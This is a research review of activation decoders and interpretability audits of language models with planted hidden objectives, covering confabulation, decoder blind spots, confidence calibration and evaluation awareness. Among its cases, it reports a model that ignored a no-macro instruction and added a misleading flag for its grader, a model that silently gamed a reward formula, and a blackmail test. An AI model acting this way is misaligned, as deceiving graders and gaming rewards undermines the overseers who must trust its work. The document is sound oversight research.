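The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since its output can be compared with the original activation. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

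To report how well this works, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares L with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) for the first and (0.2, 0.8) for the second, the squared errors are 0.18 and 0.08, which average 0.13. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.13/0.5 = 0.74. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders that Anthropic evaluated reached 0.6–0.8.

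This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text from which the activations could still be reconstructed well. The researchers therefore begin with supervised training, in which Claude Opus 4.5 summarises snippets of text and the other two models learn from the summaries. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

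The prompt for the summaries asked Opus to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of the snippet. The autoencoder learned from Opus's guesses, which is part of the reason its explanations can read like reports of a model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The method also takes a lot of computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The trained verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so using it on every token of a transcript is impractical if the transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens.

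### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

Training scores the explanation as a whole, so a false sentence can survive if it doesn't make the reconstruction worse, and it can even improve it. Suppose a passage about Korean historical records produces an activation of (1, 0), and from "The text concerns Korean historical records" the reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.4), a squared error of 0.32. The verbaliser then adds that the text cites the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a famous chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The title pushes the reconstructor further towards Korean history, and it returns (0.7, 0.3). The error falls to 0.18, so training would reward the false sentence.

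The numbers here are invented, but Anthropic's autoencoder did make that false claim about such a passage. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations, removing true ones hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. Among false claims, removing those related to the text hurt more than removing unrelated ones, so related falsehoods carry some useful information. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

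In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this is a problem with the criterion itself. Reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, but a text can do that while describing the activation wrongly. A similar system that Chalnev developed independently provides evidence of this gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property directly from the activations, were better than the explanations for classifying the same activations. Chalnev interpreted the retrieval result as mostly confirming that the cycle works, "not that the descriptions are good".

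The objective can also fail to reward true statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The explanation "it is horizontal" rules out half of them. In the autoencoders the paper studies, the reconstructor's guess must have length 1, unlike in the simpler invented examples above. If it guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The same is true of every other guess of length 1, so the verbaliser gains nothing by saying something true and informative. The paper proposes a different objective, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise.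 The explanation "it is horizontal" then helps. On three models, this objective kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

Because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together, they might also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

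### How much of the output is wrong

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), includes an explanation of a rhyming couplet about a rabbit. The explanation quotes the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the couplet. Errors like this are easy to catch by checking the text. The announcement warns that explanations may be equally wrong about the model's reasoning, which is much harder to check.

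Anthropic's researchers found that the explanations contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the explanations became more useful on tests such as predicting the target model's behaviour.

Lek and colleagues checked this independently on four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims, depending on the autoencoder. But another model, given only the explanation, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. For example, in one source passage, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the person's real name is Di'Jonn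 Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicates that someone's real name is coming up, but gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

The 76–93% figure probably overstates how much is false. A correct statement about what the model is planning to write next would count as unsupported, because it isn't in the text yet. But the figure is still far too high for anyone to accept a single sentence without checking it.

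When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. All of these change during training, so the correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes the errors. Anthropic, using different models and a different judge, had found that the rate of unsupported claims stayed flat during training. Neither team found that more training makes the claims more accurate.

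A more direct remedy is to reward accuracy. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase of training in which a language model judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and heavily hedged, presumably because vague claims are harder to mark as false. The reward covers only claims the judge can check, so it may be less effective at improving claims about the reasoning of the model being explained.

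Activation oracles hallucinate and give vague answers. Jakkli and colleagues, cited by Torrielli and colleagues, found that about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems with better training questions, activations from five layers instead of one, text written by the target model and a stronger injection. The overall score on their benchmark, where guessing would score 0, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Hallucinations at first became more common, because an oracle that makes specific claims has more chances to be wrong. Further changes raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, but many answers were still vague. Bauer and colleagues conclude that their oracles still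 hallucinate frequently.

### Reading the activation or guessing the text

Even a correct answer may reveal little about the target's internals. Activations contain a lot of information about the words that produced them, so a decoder can roughly reconstruct the text and answer from that alone. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion. For example, if a decoder reports that the target thinks the user is a doctor, it may only have recovered the word "stethoscope" and inferred the profession itself.

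Bauer and colleagues designed their training questions to make this harder. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first but might be answerable from the activations. Using these questions improved their results more than any other single change. Their benchmark also tests whether the oracle's answers change when it receives activations from identical words in different earlier contexts, since an oracle that only recovers the words would answer the same way each time.

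They also trained a model that received the text instead of the activations. Early in the project it performed about as well as the oracle, but they ran the comparison only once and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle would be little better for monitoring a model than a careful reader of the same transcript, though it could still show which information is present at a particular point.

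*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first reconstructs the source text from the activation. A separate frozen model then answers questions about the reconstruction. A person can read the reconstruction to see where an answer came from, which makes errors easier to trace, but the answers are limited to what the reconstruction contains.

Bazzani and Mossing have some evidence that autoencoders do more than recover text. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the document. Explanations that only repeated parts of the document couldn't have given it this advantage. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable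 model, did much better from the document alone, so the text did contain the clues. The verbaliser may also have done some of the inferring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it could in principle describe things the activation doesn't encode.

### Information that a decoder misses

A decoder usually reads one layer, and its accuracy depends heavily on which one. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B could find a word that the target model had learned to keep secret. The oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% of the time with those from halfway.

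Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something similar in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in how models are graded. Explanations from an autoencoder for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned these flaws. Explanations from autoencoders for a layer two thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned the specific habits that resulted, so someone using only the later layer would have found the habits but missed what connected them. Bazzani and Mossing's version reads 28 layers at once, which helped it recover secret words that show up more clearly in early layers.

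Training can also make a decoder unable to detect one particular thing. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was the worst of them at finding "leaf".

The effect was clearest for models trained only to give hints about their word. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on a model hiding "moon" did the reverse. The differences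 were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret, because every oracle did worse on those.

A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the word well above chance, so the information had not disappeared. The oracle failed later, when it turned its activations into an answer. Undoing its training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word's trace because it was present in every training example and was never the right answer.

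This result comes from one small model and five words, so it's hard to say how common such blind spots are. They matter for auditing because a hidden goal, like these secret words, might leave a trace in almost everything the model does. An auditor who trains an oracle only on the suspect model could teach it to ignore the goal they are looking for. The blind oracles also often remained confident while naming the wrong word.

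### Attaching a confidence to an answer

Torrielli and colleagues studied whether any measure of confidence could separate an oracle's good answers from its bad ones. They tested four oracles, for models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on the same kind of secret-word task. The target never writes its word, so an oracle can't find it by recovering the text. Each method produced 6,000 answers per oracle, from 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle.

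They compared five ways of producing a confidence:

- **Forced choice:** the oracle scores each of the 20 candidate words, and the winner's share of the total probability is the confidence.
- **Repeated sampling:** the oracle answers 20 times with some randomness, and the confidence is the share of answers that agree with the most common one.
- **Answer probability:** the confidence is the probability that the oracle gives to the word it writes.
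- **Fixed labels:** the researchers measure how likely the oracle is to describe its confidence as "very high" when it must choose from five labels.
- **Written number:** the oracle states its confidence from 0 to 100.

A method is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing at random. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four oracles.

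| Method | What the user needs in advance | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A list of possible answers | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Repeated sampling | Nothing, or five known secrets to tune the randomness | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Answer probability | Nothing, or more known secrets to rescale it | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Fixed labels | Nothing | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
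| Written number | Nothing | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence score that an oracle writes doesn't indicate whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Forced choice does best because most wrong free-text answers are words like "secret" or "password", often copied from the question, rather than other candidates from the list. When the oracles had to choose from the list in those same cases, they picked the right word between a third and a half of the time. They had evidently extracted more from the activations than their free-text answers showed.

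If the user has no list but knows some of the secrets, they can adjust the randomness of repeated sampling until the agreement between the sampled answers matches the accuracy on the known secrets. Five known secrets were enough for this. With more, rescaling the answer probability works about as well and needs one answer instead of 20.

Someone looking for an unknown hidden goal has neither a list of candidates nor solved examples. Repeated sampling with its default setting is then the safest choice, and is mainly useful for deciding which answers to investigate first. In Bauer and colleagues' secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Out of 1,000 cases, that leaves about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, and discards hundreds of cases that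 a single answer would have got right.

Checking whether samples agree catches random errors, but it would probably miss a blind spot like the leaf oracle's, since an oracle that has learned to ignore a word can ignore it in all 20 samples.

### When a decoder's answer deserves belief

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that an autoencoder makes without a prompt than to an oracle's answer to a direct question, because the question suggests an answer. Simply rewording the question changed their own oracles' scores by as much as ten percentage points. They also found that claims are more likely to be true when they recur in the explanations of several nearby tokens. So if an autoencoder mentions Korean history at eight of the last ten tokens and a particular king at one, it's reasonable to believe the claim about Korean history but not the one about the king.

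However, repetition can mislead when a decoder overuses certain words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which autoencoders had to find the word associated with each of several fine-tuned models. On one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of explanations for models not associated with that word. An auditor who saw "book" repeatedly could easily have mistaken it for a finding. Running the decoder on models or texts where the claim should be false would reveal this bias with little extra work.

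The best evidence comes from interventions. In the rabbit couplet, the autoencoder's explanation at the end of the first line suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. At sufficient strength, Claude stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the poems were garbled. Still, the result suggests that the activation had something to do with the rhyme.

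The explanation that passed this test also contained the invented line about a white jacket. That line was the same in both versions, so it mostly cancelled out when the researchers took the difference. The test therefore supports only the part they changed, the planned rhyme. Someone who wants to rely on several claims in an explanation has to test each of them.

So far, decoders have been less useful for predicting what will happen when the input changes. Karvonen and colleagues (2026), cited by Bazzani and Mossing, tested whether several tools, including natural language autoencoders, help predict whether an edit to the prompt will change a model's behaviour. None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, in which case better decoders won't help much.

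When a decoder doesn't mention something, that is weaker evidence than when it does. A hidden goal may be missing from an explanation because the target doesn't have one, because the decoder read the wrong layer, or because it learned to ignore that goal. An auditor can narrow this down by planting a similar goal in a copy of the target and checking whether the same decoder finds it at the same layer. If it can't, the lack of a hidden goal in its explanations of the original model is very little evidence that the model doesn't have one.

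## Does the help reveal behaviour that a model conceals?

Activation decoders would be especially useful if they could reveal what the target doesn't disclose when asked. Researchers test this with audits to which they already know the answer. They train a model to have an unwanted behaviour, train it further not to admit the behaviour, and give it to investigators to identify the behaviour. They call the altered model a model organism.

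### Audits by people

Marks and colleagues gave this task to four teams of people in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, learned its objective in two stages. It first trained on text that included invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study of reward models, which are the systems that score a model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The model's hidden objective is to please the reward model, and it favours chocolate in recipes only because of that objective.

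Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success in earlier work on this target relied crucially on access to its training data. Someone who can search that data may come across the Oxford study. Searching the data is a good way to find out what is wrong with a model, but success there isn't evidence that anyone can read the answer from the model's internals, and an outside auditor may not have the data. In another audit from 2025, Taylor and colleagues used targets that deliberately underperformed on tests, and access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify them.

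Audits by people are hard to repeat because they need auditors with time to spare, and a team that has learned the answer can't audit the same model again. Four teams are also too few to show which tools helped.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench replaces the people with an investigator agent, so the researchers could repeat each audit many times. Some of its 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular situations: one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

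Each main target is a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, trained to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. To plant each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models confessed when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers collected prompts that produced confessions and had a language model rewrite the answers to leave the confession out. Half of the models learned to imitate the rewritten answers, and the other half trained with a method that also penalised the original confessions. The models trained with the second method confessed least. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession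 gave 56 target models. All of them still showed their behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always set the target's instructions and chat with it, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. This rule is generous, because the investigator can succeed without knowing which guess is right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of target and tool set, with 13 tool sets and 11,648 audits in all.

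Black-box tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. Three of them change how the agent can prompt the target:

- Text completion drops the chat format and has the target continue a piece of raw text.
- User sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Prefilling forces the target to begin its answer with words that the agent chooses.

Each of these tools also had an automated version, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the results to the agent. A fourth black-box tool gave the agent transcripts from Petri, a separate program that tests models for misbehaviour.

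White-box tools read or change the target's internals. The agent could get readings from a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens or an activation oracle. It could also steer the target towards honesty or towards confessing by adding a direction to its activations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
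| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped with one class of easier targets, the models trained on documents and then on rewritten answers without the penalty. The five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering lowered that average by doing 11 points worse than chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best, while the sparse autoencoder and logit lens were of little use overall.

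These gains didn't carry over to other targets. For models trained on conversations, again without the penalty, the agent succeeded 34.4% of the time with white-box tools and 33.5% without them. For models trained with the penalty, white-box tools made the agent 3.5 to 3.8 points worse on average. Even on the easiest class, automated text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time, far above the white-box average.

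Each class has only 14 models, so a single behaviour can move its average a lot. In the easiest class, the agent found one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The increase from 1 to 14 is enough to raise the oracle's average for the class by almost six points. The researchers had used this behaviour and five others while developing the tools, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the tools work. But they had also developed the tools on conversation-trained models, where white-box tools barely helped, so tuning probably doesn't fully explain the result.

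The success of the black-box tools may also depend heavily on how the behaviours were planted. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's failings may well produce similar documents when it continues raw text. Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two document-trained classes. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the conversation-trained half. On the hardest class, the conversation-trained models with the penalty, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

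### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Some tools produced informative output when the researchers examined them separately but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents underuse tools. Agents with text completion never called it in two thirds of their audits. On the behaviours that the automated version reliably found, they succeeded only about 15% of the time. Agents with prefilling often made the target begin with words it would probably have said anyway, which reveals nothing new. The automated versions did better largely because they left the agent no choice about whether or how to use the tools.

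Noisy tools can also distract an agent from work it would otherwise have done well. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped agents detect one model's habit of deferring to users even when they're wrong, which they found in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone. But agents detected another model's strong concerns about animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Honesty steering was worse, because it often made targets admit to faults they didn't have.

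The last reason is that recognising evidence for a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the hypothesis. One target model writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

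Better software can fix the first problem, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap. The gap means that an audit measures the tool and the investigator together, so a poor result for activation oracles with Haiku 4.5 doesn't show that the oracles' output contained nothing useful.

### Natural language autoencoders in an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a more favourable result for white-box tools. They had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the target from the human audits, and chose that model because it had no knowledge of the original study. They gave the agent various combinations of conversation, training-data search, a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder. An audit succeeded only if the agent's report went beyond noticing the chocolate and established that the target had knowledge of the flaws in reward models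 as a documented phenomenon.

Agents could find this root cause without any training data, using only the natural language autoencoder and conversation. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the autoencoder over the response. The explanations described the behaviour as a case of known reward-model biases. In a preliminary test, some explanations named the Oxford study.

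The natural language autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, because they usually found the Oxford documents almost at once. These agents did better than those with all the data, which tended to assume that the fault came from later training and searched there. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

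The set-up may have favoured the natural language autoencoder. Its training text didn't include the Oxford documents, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the target, which had already learned from them. Its descriptions of activations may therefore have come partly from what it had already learned about the study. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the target has learned, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the explanations describe what was active at that moment.

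The researchers also added a clause to the marking instructions to credit evidence from a model's internals, because they found that an earlier version gave it too little credit. The change is reasonable, since a report can be right without citing training data, but it helps a tool whose output can state the root cause in words. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until the automatic marks agreed with theirs.

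Even with these advantages, the natural language autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of unwanted habits that agents found. It mainly helped them explain habits they had already noticed.

### Audits of ordinary Claude models

Anthropic has also used natural language autoencoders to audit models with no deliberately planted behaviour. These findings can't be checked against a known answer, so how convincing they are depends on the other evidence.

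The best-supported case concerns early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, explanations suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker well before it replied in Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian before that word, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five transcripts, each involving a different language, explanations mentioned the language Claude was about to use and hardly ever mentioned others. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

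In another case, Claude used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. A separate method that traces how features influence an answer also showed that features for a number ending in 91 outweighed those for one ending in 92.

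Some explanations in this case mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Their reading is plausible, but the tracing method supports only the account of where 491 came from.

A third case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added a line to its code that read "No_macro_used=True". According to the explanations, it was thinking about how to mislead whatever would grade its work, though it wrote nothing about this.

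The researchers studied similar reasoning in Opus 4.6 with a simpler task, in which a user asks for an odd number but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, then used the difference between the original and edited versions to change the model's activations, as they had with the rabbit couplet. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and changing its activations this way had more effect than a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal a reward the model doesn't mention, but it is only indirect support for the claim about Mythos, which involves a different model and task.

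### Whether a model knows that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so auditors want to know when this happens. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that the engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning any suspicion of a test, but an explanation of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

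Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such remarks to measure awareness of being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if the explanation of any of them referred to a test. On ordinary coding work, this flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never said that it suspected a test.

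Nobody can directly observe whether Claude thinks it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when they steered Claude's activations towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they steered the other way. It stayed the same or fell when they rewrote 11 sets of test questions to sound more realistic, though several of these differences were too small to mean much.

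Together, the checks support comparisons between sets of transcripts, but not the percentages themselves. The measure uses 50 tokens per transcript, so if each explanation had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test for no reason, the measure would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) from these errors alone. It can also miss awareness of being tested. On the blackmail test, Claude voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the measure flagged, apparently because the suspicion took up only a small part of a long response, which the 50 tokens mostly missed. Even the explanations of tokens right next to that part didn't mention a test.

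*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which researchers ask an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. They ask with the two options in each order and average the results, in case the oracle favours the last option. This removes one bias, but by asking the question, the researchers still tell the oracle what to look for.

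### Why the studies disagree

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system called CHIVE, which looks for unexpected behaviour that nobody planted and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in some code. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model made the mistake. The researchers found no advantage for activation-reading tools over the transcript alone.

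The full paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), turns these experiments into a test. Each item is a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, which leaves out the unclear cases. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each was an idea that the investigating agent had chosen to test.

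| | Sheshadri and colleagues | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 56 versions of Llama with planted behaviours | One version of Claude with a planted objective | Models with unexpected behaviour that nobody planted |
| Task | Name the behaviour in ten guesses | Find the root cause | Predict whether an edit changes the behaviour |
| White-box tools compared with | Chat and black-box prompting tools | Conversation, with or without training-data search | Reading the transcript |
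| Result for white-box tools | A gain on one class of targets, none or a loss on the others | A gain for natural language autoencoders in most conditions, none for sparse autoencoders | No gain |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Karvonen and colleagues gave the agent a possible cause and asked whether it was right, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their tool mainly for suggesting possible causes. A tool could be good at suggesting that Claude takes the user for a Russian speaker but no help in predicting what happens when someone removes the vodka from the prompt.

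In both studies with planted behaviours, white-box tools helped with targets that had trained on documents describing the behaviour. Such a target has probably learned the behaviour as a concept linked to words that a decoder can repeat. In AuditBench, the tools hardly helped with models that had learned a behaviour only from examples, perhaps because they have no such concept.

The agents also used the tools differently. AuditBench took its readings for the oracle from 50 general-purpose prompts, so a behaviour that appears only in unusual situations may never have been active. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agent could provoke a strange response and then examine it. Their agent also used a more capable model, which may have been better at interpreting the readings.

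The most important difference is probably the baseline. The natural language autoencoder did better than conversation alone, but in AuditBench automated prompting also did much better than conversation alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't include automated prompting of that kind among their main tools, so their result doesn't show that reading activations adds anything to automated prompting. A fairer test would give the same agent the autoencoder and automated prompting, separately and together, on targets that include models trained only on examples.

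For now, the evidence favours varied prompting as the first step in finding an unknown behaviour. It takes fewer resources than training a decoder and has a better record. Natural language autoencoders look more useful afterwards, when someone has found a strange behaviour and wants to explain it.

### What a planted behaviour can show

Planted behaviours let researchers compare tools on the same targets with a known answer. They can also show, for example, that a model's activations can contain a secret that its answers don't reveal. Bersia and Gaintseva's models would not reveal their secret word, but an oracle could often find it in their activations. It is much harder to use such experiments to estimate how often a tool would find a behaviour that nobody planted.

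Planting a behaviour may leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that emerges in ordinary training may be more spread out. The traces were extremely clear in the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple detector for such models from pairs of prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. The detector separated inputs that triggered the behaviour from inputs that didn't with an AUROC above 0.99. The two groups of activations were so far apart that many other directions would have separated them too.

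AuditBench found that the method of planting a behaviour also matters, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes the same from model organisms trained in different ways. In one of its tests, an oracle describes how the altered model's activations differ from a reference model's, and an investigator has to name the behaviour from these descriptions. This requires a reference model without the behaviour. Someone auditing a finished model may have an earlier version, but can't be sure that it lacks the behaviour.

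There is also doubt about whether planted behaviours are a suitable test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something, from simpler kinds. A stick insect deceives predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent will conclude. The worry is that advanced AI systems will deceive strategically, as the poker player does.

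A model that has learned to replace confessions with rewritten answers may be acting on reflex rather than strategy. Smith and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does more than what it believes, so it may produce reflexes where researchers wanted strategy. Reflexes and strategy might have little in common internally, so a detector that works on one could fail on the other.

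Another complication is that a model may be role-playing. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which it was a Secret Service guard who could hide a security breach from the president, it added stage directions about its posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. AuditBench's targets also play a character, PRISM-4, and it's hard to say whether they are concealing something or acting the part of a model that is. Researchers also can't assume that a model believes the documents it was trained on. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which such training sometimes failed to produce the intended belief, especially when the belief was implausible. AuditBench partly avoids this problem by checking that its targets show the behaviour, but this check doesn't establish why they show it.

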